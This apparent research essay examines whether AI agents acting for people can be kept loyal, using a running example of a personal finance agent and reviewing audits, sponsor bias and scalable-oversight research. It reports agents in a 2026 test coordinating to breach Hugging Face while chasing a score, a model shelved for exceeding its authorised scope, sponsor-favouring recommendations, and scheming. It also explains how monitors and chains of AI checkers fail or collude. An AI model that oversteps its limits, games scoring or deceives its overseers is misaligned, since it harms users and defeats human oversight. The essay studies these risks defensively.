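How good the checks can be depends on whether people can understand the work of an agent smarter than they are. A larger penalty for misbehaviour could also help. Phelps, in *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, suggests that whoever runs an agent should put down a deposit and lose it if an audit uncovers misbehaviour. If the deposit raised L to 1,000, checking a tenth of all actions would be enough, even if the checks detected only 5% of cases.

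The same arithmetic makes a good record on small tasks less reassuring when more is at stake. If Ana checks 10% of actions and detects half the cheating in those she checks, she deters only gains up to 5. An agent that has run small errands faultlessly for years might still cheat when she gives it access to her $60,000, because the gain is now much larger. If the gain is more than the penalty of 100, the agent comes out ahead by cheating even if she is certain to catch it. This only matters if the agent was loyal because of the checks. An agent that never wanted to cheat gains nothing from it, so it would be just as safe with her savings.

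Ana has one advantage over the broker's clients, because millions of people may use copies of the same agent. If each check has a 5% chance of detecting a flaw, 60 independent checks by different users have about a 95% chance of detecting it at least once. But the users would have to share what they found, and the extra checks would add nothing if everyone overlooked the same trick.

It is also unclear what an AI loses when someone catches it being disloyal. Ana can dismiss her agent, but the agent loses something only if it has aims that dismissal would frustrate. The supplier can lose customers or pay a fine. The condition is therefore a better fit for disloyalty that profits a company than for disloyalty that comes from the agent's own goals.

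An agent that serves Ana well at first could become less loyal in at least three ways. Training may have given it slightly wrong goals that show only in new situations. A supplier or a shop may profit when the agent favours someone else. Or disloyal agents may spread because they end up with more money or more users.

### Goals that training got slightly wrong

A farmer's contract to deliver peas may set a price but not cover what happens if the peas are rotten. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares contracts like this to the goals that developers give an AI, since neither can cover every situation. People can fill a gap in a contract by turning to custom, common sense or a judge, but an AI that meets a gap in its goals acts on whatever tendencies its training happened to give it.

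Hadfield and Koh accept that AI agents are built to optimise something but conclude that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite a language model that researchers trained to put security flaws into computer code. Although this training covered only code, the model also gave terrible advice on other subjects, such as telling a user with marital problems to hire an assassin.

A milder example is closer to what a shopping agent does. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories. The models mostly named Nike when asked for a running shoe brand, but mostly chose Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. The favourite changed in 26 of the 42 categories, usually from the market leader to a smaller or more specialist brand.

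Parikh then looked at three models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The largest change generally came from preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers is better. It raised the share of picks that went to the specialist brand by 11 to 24 percentage points, even though the training examples barely mentioned brands. In one model's 260,000 pairs of answers, the better answer named the brand in question only three times. The same stage affected other choices too. One model's chance of choosing pesto when asked for a sauce rose from 5% before any of this training to 67% after it.

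Parikh suspects that the taste came from the other AI models that judged which answers were better. In the one testable case, preference training moved the picks 8 points towards the judge's favourite brands. The questions were short and gave no personal details, so an agent that knew Ana well might choose differently. But she could still end up with running shoes that neither she nor the developer had any reason to prefer.

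One unexpected pair of shoes hardly matters, and Brooks may well be the better choice, but the models mostly make the same choices. Hadfield and Koh point out that many agents' mistakes cancel out only if the mistakes are independent. If millions of agents share a bias, prices stop reflecting what people want, and shops start stocking what agents choose.

An agent might also pursue its own goal and hide this from its principal, which AI researchers call scheming. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that this is the same problem economists have long studied, in which agents want something different from their principals and know things their principals don't. If so, economists' usual remedies, such as rewarding agents for revealing what they know, might also apply to AI. But those remedies work by changing what the agent gets, so whoever uses them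 first has to find out what the agent wants.

### Suppliers and shops that profit from disloyalty

Suppliers can make money by letting others pay for an agent's favour. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and was reportedly earning about $100 million a year from them within six weeks. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) explains that better AI can match advertisements to Ana's needs more profitably, but that she also loses more when an advertisement spoils its advice. The risk of driving her away should limit how far the supplier goes, as long as she notices that the advice is worse. But the same paper cites an experiment in which people trusted an AI less when it disclosed an advertisement, so a supplier may lose users' trust by disclosing its advertisements.

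Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether models would side with a sponsor against the user. In one test, a model plays a travel assistant whose company has a sponsorship deal with some airlines. A customer wants to fly to Mumbai and can choose between two flights on similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. According to a summary by the marketing company Goodie, 18 of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time, although the travel company only mildly suggested favouring sponsors.

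Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten models that anyone can download and two older ones from OpenAI.

| What the model did | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 47% | 53% |
| Brought up a sponsored flight after the user had chosen another | 42% | 45% |
| When it did so, failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly | 72% | 69% |
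| Promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress | 96% | 100% |
| Recommended the sponsored flight after the user asked for a neutral comparison table | 1% | 0% |

In the payday test, the models were following the company's instructions to promote the lenders. They could harm the borrower without having a hidden goal, because the company's interests differed from the borrower's.

The bottom row of the table is the most encouraging. A request of about thirty tokens, roughly a sentence, almost eliminated the bias towards expensive flights. But Ana would have to know to ask. If her agent buys flights while she is at work, she may never see a recommendation or get the chance to ask for a table.

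The exact percentages call for some caution. In the first attempt to repeat the flight test, the sponsored rate was only 4.7%, because the model judging the answers ran out of space before giving a verdict. Rates also varied from 17% to 81% among the downloadable models. Goodie's figures for the original test range from 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Since some developers' models favor sponsors much less often than others, the bias isn't inevitable in language models.

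There is less evidence that agents favour their own makers. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's recommended Claude 92% of the time, compared with 15% for other companies' models. (Parikh used Claude to help run the study and draft the paper.) But the models didn't favour their makers' other products, and Google's were less likely than others to recommend Google's search engine and browser. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), three chatbots associated positive words with their own names more than with their rivals' names. For GPT-4o the preference disappeared when researchers used it through the interface for software developers, perhaps because it couldn't identify itself there. This looks more like a preference for a name than an attempt to increase sales.

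A supplier could also steer Ana by influencing which questions her agent asks, without biasing how it uses her answers. Suppose she wants a light camera, and a sponsor's camera has the best battery. The agent asks whether battery life matters to her, and she truthfully says yes. It never asks about weight, so it recommends the sponsor's camera. An auditor who checked only whether the recommendation fitted Ana's answers would find nothing wrong. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this idea with simulated shoppers and a recommender that was given no information about the sponsorship. The paper makes no claim about losses to real customers.

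### Pressure from outside the agent

Shops and websites can influence an agent even if its supplier is honest. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models on pages with nudges, which are design features that steer people without forcing them, such as a preselected option. The models were highly susceptible. They remained so when they reasoned more before acting, which mostly changed which nudges worked. But *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that a well-known brand had an advantage mainly when the products were otherwise identical, so the user loses little in those cases.

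Agents also get information from outside tools, such as flight-search services, and those tools can contain advertisements. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 publicly accessible servers that offer such tools and found signs of advertising on only 579 of them (0.57%). The search couldn't cover about 160,000 other servers that require a login. Advertisers seem to be preparing for more, because 173 advertising networks already target agents.

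The advertisements that do exist are poorly labelled. Only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and nearly two-thirds of the links did not show where they led. Even a proper label reaches only the model, whose reply to the user may leave it out. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard label that the user's app would display regardless of what the model wrote. That would help Ana when she reads a list of options, but not when her agent buys something without showing her a list.

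An older experiment suggests that an agent's choices depend on who will see its reasons. Phelps describes an agent that represented the oil company Shell while helping a customer who preferred an electric car. The agent chose a petrol-powered Porsche when only Shell would see its reasons, but was more likely to choose the electric car when the customer would see them. The models date from 2023, but the result is what the deterrence condition would predict. It also suggests that Ana's agent should explain its choices to her, not just to its supplier.

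### Agents that spread because they take more

Disloyal agents can spread even if nobody prefers them. Suppose Ana can choose between an agent that costs $10 a month and a free one that takes commissions, which cost her $15 a month in worse deals. She can see the $10 but not the $15, so she picks the free one. If the free agent starts with 1% of the market and its user base grows 50% a year relative to its rival's, it will have half the market in just over 11 years.

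Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, fears a more general version of this. Organisms, corrupt bureaucracies and companies obsessed with growth all tend to expand their own influence, so they can come to dominate a system unless something competes with or suppresses them. He expects the same of AI systems that seek influence for whatever reason, and he expects them to try to game any test used to find them.

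Hadfield and Koh describe a mathematical model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which this process goes as far as it can. Machines in the model can produce either goods for people or more machines. A few "mutant" machines copy themselves slightly faster than the rest, and buyers can't perfectly tell them from ordinary ones. In every stable outcome the mutants take over, and eventually machines produce only more machines and people consume nothing.

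The result is alarming, but companies decide how many copies of today's agents to run, and they mostly run the ones that customers will pay for. Selection therefore favours whatever customers notice. If they notice a friendly tone and a confident monthly report, agents will get better at those. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as open questions when selection will favour cautious AI systems over overconfident ones, and when it will reward persuasion instead of accuracy. If independent auditors published the $15 that the free agent costs its users, selection could favour the loyal agent.

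### How much could people lose?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks losses from disloyal AI would stay modest. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he argues that they should grow roughly in proportion to how much the agents do. If an agent makes Ana $1,000 and she loses $50 because it isn't perfectly loyal, one that makes her $2,000 might cost her $100. Her net gain would still rise from $950 to $1,900.

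Hanson bases this on the economic literature about principals and agents, which runs to many thousands of papers. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, such as hidden information, unpredictable results and agents who can coordinate with each other, but they haven't found that smarter agents are worse, all else equal. In most of their models, agents reason perfectly, and the losses are usually limited. He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king who needs advisers, and it isn't obvious that the king would be better off with stupid ones.

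Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered in *And the AI would have got away with it too* that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, so their loyalty depends on detection and punishment. A commenter suggested testing Hanson's example by comparing how often advisers overthrew child monarchs and adult ones. If the rates were similar, a gap in wisdom might matter less than people think.

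*What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, a 2020 review by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, concludes that the literature offers neither much reassurance nor much reason for alarm. After searching extensively and talking to specialists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The perfectly rational agents in this literature mostly work for perfectly rational principals, so the models don't show what happens when one side is much cleverer than the other.

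Almost all the models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Carlier and Davidson give an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic. The machine finds a chemical reaction that works very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates. A principal who had foreseen this would have ruled it out, so we can't use a model that assumes such foresight to estimate how likely the accident is.

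Hanson replied that ordinary employers are often unaware of what their employees might do, and that critics can always complain about a theory's assumptions. He wanted his critics to show why AI would be radically different. That is a fair demand, and the review doesn't meet it. But Hanson can't derive a firm upper limit on losses from models that leave out this unawareness.

Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't require extreme losses. If agents can keep and save even a small part of what they earn, people's share of wealth could slowly shrink, as in the arithmetic for owners. Carlier and Davidson first wrote that agents would inevitably keep something, but weakened the claim after a reader pointed out that strong competition might leave agents with nothing. AI is easy to copy, so competition between agents could be fierce. But copies of one model may also coordinate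 easily, which Hanson himself lists among the things that make delegation harder.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

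The attack fits the idea of slightly wrong goals better than the other explanations. No sponsor paid for it, and the agents don't seem to have been gathering resources for themselves. They went well beyond what anyone had authorised to pursue a score. The attack also shows that copies of an agent can work together in ways their principal didn't intend, which weakens the case for using one copy to check another.

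Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

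These cases are worrying, but we can't infer from them how often a personal agent would overstep. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test of hacking, which is very different from renewing someone's insurance. The shelved release also shows that checks can work, because the company found the fault before the public got the model and gave up a product launch as a result.

There is some evidence that models can get better at serving users. The version of GPT-4o that Maier and colleagues tested recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, compared with about 71% implied by the original study. They think later safety training is the simplest explanation. The bias also nearly disappeared when users asked for a table, which shows that models follow a user's clear instructions well.

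But better instruction-following helps whoever gives the instructions. If Ana tells her agent to find the cheapest flight and the agent's supplier tells it to favour a sponsor, a more obedient agent is better for her only if it puts her instructions first. OpenAI's incidents involved agents going beyond what anyone asked, while the sponsorship tests involved agents doing what the wrong person asked, so progress on one problem needn't bring progress on the other.

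### What would settle it

Mystery shoppers could answer much of the question about suppliers within months. They would send the same requests to agents that earn commissions and to agents funded by subscriptions, then compare what each user paid with the best deal available. They would also need to record which questions each agent asked and what it recommended. Repeating the test after publishing the results would show whether disloyal agents lose customers, and so whether selection favors agents that are loyal to Ana.

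An agent's goals are harder to test. An outside evaluator could give each new generation of models the same tasks, include opportunities to overstep that range from trivial to very valuable, and count how often the models take them. If the count kept falling as models became more capable, even for the most valuable opportunities and when the models had no sign that anyone was watching, that would be good evidence that training can produce agents whose goal is to serve their principals. If it fell only for small opportunities, or only when the models could tell they were being tested, Ana would be relying on deterrence, and she should be much more careful about how much money she lets her agent control.

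## Can a person check an agent smarter than themselves?

Ana's agent manages her savings and writes the monthly report on its own performance. If it has been favouring its maker's funds, it probably won't mention this in the report. Clients of human brokers have the same problem, but they can usually find somebody who understands the market as well as the broker does. With a very capable agent, there may be no person who understands the market as well as the agent does.

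The result is the easiest thing for Ana to check. She can get her balance from her bank without relying on the agent, and she would notice if $10,000 went missing. A small, steady loss is much harder to see. Suppose her agent earns 1 percentage point a year less than an index fund would, and luck typically moves the difference by 5 points in either direction each year. Over n years, luck moves the average difference by about 5/√n points. Statisticians usually want an effect to be about twice as large as the typical movement from luck before they rule luck out, so Ana would need about 100 years of results. Comparing results with other users might not help much, because copies of the same agent would probably make similar investments and share the same luck.

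Ana could also check whether the reasons in the agent's report make sense. But if the agent voted for a merger, a capable agent could have written an equally sensible explanation for voting against it. Researchers use the term consultancy for this arrangement, in which one AI argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it and decides whether to accept the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes experiments in which the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate than when two advisers argued against each other. When the advisers were human, many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites another experiment in which judges were less accurate with stronger advisers because they agreed with them more often.

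The same 2026 paper proposes that users ignore how convincing an answer sounds and accept it only if it passes a set of checks, each with a known maximum chance of letting a false claim through. If five independent checks each let through at most a fifth of false claims, at most about 1 in 3,000 false claims will pass all five. Ana could check the fees in her report this way. It is hard to think of a similar check for whether a merger was a good idea.

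The report is least useful for judging the choices the agent didn't make. If another fund held the same shares and charged half as much, the report could be entirely true and Ana would still be paying more than she needed to. To find out, she would have to know about the other fund already or get someone else to look for it.

### Getting help with the checking

Ana could ask a second AI to criticise her agent's report. It might point out the cheaper fund, or that the agent compared its returns with an unusually weak year. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites studies in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems.

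In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. One might argue that Ana's agent should have backed the merger, and the other that it shouldn't have. This is meant to make false claims harder to defend, because an equally clever opponent is trying to expose them. But it works only if true arguments are generally more persuasive than false ones and the two AIs really are opponents.

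An independent auditor can examine things Ana never sees, such as the agent's full records and its dealings with thousands of other users. The auditor still has to understand those records, which is hard if the agent is much more capable than the auditor.

Ana could also have the agent handle small matters alone and ask her about anything large or hard to undo. She would then have perhaps five decisions a month to think about instead of hundreds, but this wouldn't help her find mistakes in the small matters.

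### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well weaker AIs can supervise stronger ones. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They then gave each model an Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning:

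p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here p is the chance that the overseer wins, G is the overseer's rating and H is its opponent's. The overseer wins half the time if the ratings are equal, and one game in 11 if it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers. From the trends, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer were 400 points behind in general ability.

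| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AIs argue for opposite ones | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other methods, but a judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time. The estimates also get worse as the capability gap grows.

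Some of the same results are encouraging. In every game except Backdoor Code, extra general ability helped the overseer more than its opponent. In Backdoor Code, smarter models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but they were no better at hiding their flaws.

The experiments also differ greatly from the case of Ana's savings. The models deceived because they were instructed to, and they only acted out an escape. The hidden flaws were often obvious to humans, so a person might have done better than the AI overseers.

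In *FormalJudge* (2026), AI judges also became much less accurate at detecting deception by AI agents as the agents got larger, and letting the judges reason at length didn't reliably help. Accuracy fell much less when the AI judge only extracted simple facts from the agent's record and a conventional logic program worked out whether those facts broke a rule. A judge with 7 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) could then check an agent with 72 billion quite accurately. For Ana, this method would suit a rule like "never buy a fund that pays my agent's maker", but not one like "invest wisely".

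AI companies may not be using much of this yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using these oversight methods in production. Developers don't publish everything they do, but Ana shouldn't assume her agent has already been through a debate.

### Why more AI checkers don't remove the trust problem

If Ana's agent is too capable for her to check directly, she could try to check it in steps. An AI she trusts could check a slightly stronger one, which could then check a stronger one still, until the last checker is nearly as capable as the agent. Engels and colleagues call this nested oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

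The table uses their formula for a total gap of 800 points, assuming that skill at the game rises in line with general ability for both sides. In the last column, the game favours the checker so much that the checker would beat an equally capable opponent 10 times out of 11.

| Steps | Even game | Game that favours the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

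If checking is as hard as cheating, extra checkers make failure more likely, because each one adds another chance of failure. If checking is much easier than cheating, a chain of four checkers is far better than a single checker but still fails two times out of three.

This calculation treats each step as independent. Checkers trained on similar data might share a blind spot, in which case the fourth would miss whatever the first three missed. The checkers might also cooperate with the agent, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated with each other. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters could work together to deceive the judge.

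If Ana relies on a chain of checkers to tell her whether her agent is loyal, she has to judge whether the checkers are loyal and independent of the agent. That may well be easier to judge, since a checker doesn't need access to her money and she could get one from a rival company. But she still has to trust somebody's answer, and she is no better at auditing the checkers than at auditing the agent.

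### How people behave as checkers

People tend to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. Recchia and colleagues looked for it in an experiment with 192 people, who each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants guessed first, then talked to GPT-3.5 (an old OpenAI model) and could change their answer. They knew that the model was usually, but not always, right.

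Participants got 55% of the questions right on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so someone who always accepted them would have scored higher than the average participant.

Telling people about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They weren't more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong, which matters more for a checker.

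People sometimes overcame the model's mistakes by questioning it. In 72 conversations, a participant got the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. In another 20, the model simply gave the right answer this time. A more capable agent would probably contradict itself less often, so this method may stop working on the agents Ana most needs to check.

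In a second study, participants checked an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The pair usually did better than either alone when the person was better at the task, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better. Ana would probably lower her returns if she reviewed every decision a smarter agent made.

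Reviewing an agent's decisions can still be worthwhile for a person who makes the ordinary ones worse on average, but only if she catches the rare disaster. Suppose her agent gains $1 on each of 1,000 decisions and then loses $5,000 on one terrible one, leaving her $4,000 down. If she had wiped out the gains from half of the good decisions but stopped the terrible one, she would be $500 ahead.

The best data on how people check their agents come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

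A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the requests were probably safe. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful user and a careless user could both approve 97% of requests. The careful user might refuse the dangerous one, while the careless user, who refuses requests more or less at random, would almost always let it through.

Users also ask for fewer requests as they gain experience. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found a gradual shift towards letting the agent work alone. Blockchain News reports the figures:

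| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action gets automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% after 750 sessions |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users let the agent act without approval more often, but they also interrupted it more often. They may have switched from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble, which would be a sensible way to supervise an agent that is usually right. Some probably wanted more automatic approval from the start but took a while to change the default setting, which was manual approval at the time.

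Anthropic has since made auto mode, which skips many of the permission requests, the default on several plans. It says auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure in its own tests. Anthropic benefits when people use the agent more, but if the result is right, manual review was adding very little safety. The programmers could also read code, while Ana would be watching for problems in a field that her agent understands and she doesn't.

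### When the agent shapes the person who checks it

Ana learns most of what she knows about investing from her agent. If every report for five years compares her returns with a savings account that pays 1%, she may come to think a 4% return is excellent, even if an index fund earned 7%. The agent doesn't have to intend this. If its developer trains it on which reports people like, it will write more of them.

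*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, offers the best evidence of how often AI distorts people's judgement. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation rarely shows what someone values, so the study mostly measures the potential for distortion. A Claude model rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

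| What the study looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

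The researchers found no signs that people's value judgements had actually become distorted, though such distortion would be hard to detect. In some of the other cases, people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things such as "it wasn't me".

These rates are low, but the study estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

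User ratings are more worrying for Ana. People gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings fell below average only in cases such as the messages, where people often realised what had happened. If Ana's "Great, keep it up" works like a thumbs-up, she may be more likely to say it when the report has misled her.

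Training on such approval could in principle make the problem worse. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged distorting answers. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users rated, potential distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this might reflect a change in who leaves ratings or what they are willing to discuss.

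The study is limited to one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether someone's judgement changed over months. The actual cases exclude people who never realise they were misled or never come back to mention it. The study also covers advice rather than agents that act for people, and Ana would see even less of what an agent did.

Under the study's definition, losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. People who use satellite navigation have lost little by forgetting how to steer by the stars. Ana could forget how to place a trade without much harm, but if she forgets what a reasonable fee is, she can no longer tell whether her agent is overcharging her.

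One possible defence is a second AI that follows Ana's conversations with the first. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a "warden" that reads the whole exchange, except for the other AI's private reasoning, and after each turn either sends the person a private warning or stays silent. It can't block anything, so the person still decides. A warden could tell Ana that a savings account is the wrong comparison, but it would also influence what she thinks.

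### An approval system that doesn't rely on judgement

Wang (2026), in *AESP*, proposes a way to let an agent spend money quickly within limits that a person has set. It is meant for cryptocurrency payments, but the idea would work with a bank account. The software that signs payments runs separately from the agent and first checks that:

1. the payment is below a maximum size
2. it falls within permitted hours
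3. the recipient is on an approved list
4. it uses an approved payment network
5. it uses an approved type of transaction
6. it isn't the agent's first payment, if the person wants to review that one
7. enough money will remain in the account
8. it fits within daily, weekly and monthly budgets.

A payment that passes all eight checks goes through without involving anyone. If it fails one, the person gets a request on their phone and by default has 30 minutes to respond. Some changes to the rules, such as a higher budget, require a fingerprint or face scan. The person can also freeze the agent at any time, although this doesn't recover money already sent.

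Wang gives example limits of 100 units per payment, 500 a day and 5,000 a month. If the units were dollars, an agent that had turned completely against Ana would need a year to spend her $60,000, and could send it only to recipients she had approved. She would have this protection even if she understood nothing about the agent's plans.

Nobody knows yet how well the system works in practice. Wang reports that the software has 208 tests of its own functions, but gives no results on security or speed. The planned evaluation would use 1,000 artificial attacks and 500 legitimate requests. The targets are to block at least 90% of the attacks automatically, stop or query no more than 5% of the legitimate requests, and add less than 200 milliseconds to each payment. The first target is a little confusing, because the full system sends payments that fail a check to a person instead of blocking them.

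About 50 of the planned attacks consist of payments that each obey every rule but together use up the day's budget within minutes. The eight checks limit the damage but don't detect the attack. The system also fails if the agent can reach the signing software directly.

Wang acknowledges that approval fatigue is also a problem. The system doesn't yet limit how many requests a person can receive, so an attacker could trigger 50 in half an hour and wait for the person to start approving them without looking. A fingerprint proves that Ana agreed to raise the budget, but not that she understood why her agent requested the increase.

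### What would still work with a much smarter agent

The controls most likely to keep working when the agent is much smarter than Ana are those that don't require her to follow its reasoning. A spending limit works however clever the agent is, as long as the agent can't change it or talk her into changing it. She could guard against persuasion by requiring a week's delay and her sister's agreement before any limit goes up. A freeze also works if she keeps the keys to the account and another agent could take over. Delays make mistakes easier to undo, although they slow things down. Simple rules that a conventional program can check should also work fairly well.

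A person could still detect large losses by comparing the agent's results with an index fund, but approving individual decisions based on the agent's own explanation probably wouldn't help much. AI critics and debates are somewhere in between, and their usefulness depends on how much easier it is to find a mistake than to hide one.

With a much smarter agent, Ana would have only partial effective control. She might keep most of her ability to stop it and some of her ability to change what it does, but lose most of her understanding of it. She could limit her possible losses without ever knowing whether she was getting a good deal, because an agent could obey every rule she set and still cost her 1 percentage point a year.

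Researchers could test whether people can check a smarter agent by giving several hundred people a simulated portfolio managed by an AI agent for six months and paying them according to how it performed. The agents would occasionally make planted bad choices, some crude and some subtle. One group would get only a monthly report. Other groups would get the report plus either a critic from another developer or a debate, and a final group would have fixed limits on the agent but no report. The researchers would repeat the test with increasingly capable agents, record how many planted choices people caught and how much money they lost, and compare each group's results with those of someone who approved everything. The test would have to last months because people who check carefully in the first week may be approving choices without checking them by the tenth.

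If people with only a report caught fewer planted choices as the agents improved, while losses under fixed limits stayed the same, Ana should rely on limits and spend less time reading reports. If people with a critic still caught the subtle choices when the agent was much more capable than the critic, AI oversight would scale better than the four games suggest.

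## Does competition push people out of the loop?

Suppose Ana's agent needs 20 steps to move her savings to a better account, and each step takes one minute. The job takes 20 minutes if the agent never asks her anything, and 220 minutes if she approves every step and takes ten minutes to answer each time.

If asking a person makes an agent's work slower or worse, people who insist on being asked will lose to people who don't. The argument that people will stop taking part depends on this, because it holds only if each person gains by delegating more.

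| | Agent takes 1 minute a step | Agent is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| No approvals | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| One approval | 30 minutes (1.5 times slower) | 12 minutes (6 times slower) |
| Approval at every step | 220 minutes (11 times slower) | 202 minutes (101 times slower) |

In general, approvals multiply the time a task takes by

1 + (k × a) / (n × t)

where k is the number of approvals, a is how long each one takes, n is the number of steps and t is the time per step. As t shrinks, the same approvals cost relatively more. To keep the slowdown at 1.5 with the faster agent, Ana would have to answer in one minute instead of ten, or approve ten tasks at once. Either way she would have a tenth as long to think about each task.

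The slowdown doesn't always matter. Ana's agent can do other work while it waits, and if her home insurance runs out next month, she loses nothing by taking 202 minutes to renew it. But if the agent is trying to buy the last concert ticket, waiting for even one approval may take too long.

Her attention also costs money. If she values her time at $36 an hour, a ten-minute approval costs $6. That makes the task seven times as expensive when the agent's own work costs $1, and 61 times as expensive when it costs 10 cents, but the extra cost is $6 in both cases. So although competition on speed becomes harsher as agents improve, competition on price may not, because many customers would pay $6 for something they care about.

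### When a person is worth the delay

An approval pays for itself if it prevents more than $6 of losses on average. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of tasks, each mistake costs $6,000, and a person would catch half of them. Approval then prevents an average of $30 in losses per task. If a better agent makes the mistake in only 0.1% of tasks, that figure falls to $3, which is too little to justify approval. Approval would then be worthwhile only if people caught more of the remaining mistakes, or if the tasks became important enough for each mistake to cost more.

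It takes a lot of evidence to know that an agent has become this reliable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests skipping review only after checking about 3/q tasks of the same kind and finding no errors, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. In the example, approval breaks even at an error rate of 0.2%, so the rule requires about 1,500 checks without an error.

A company in a hurry might not wait for them. If its agent makes the mistake in 0.5% of tasks, it has about a 61% chance of getting through its first 100 tasks without one. Until a mistake happens, the company looks cheaper than a careful rival. If customers bear the losses, it may keep looking cheaper afterward, so competition can push people out of the loop even where they are worth their cost.

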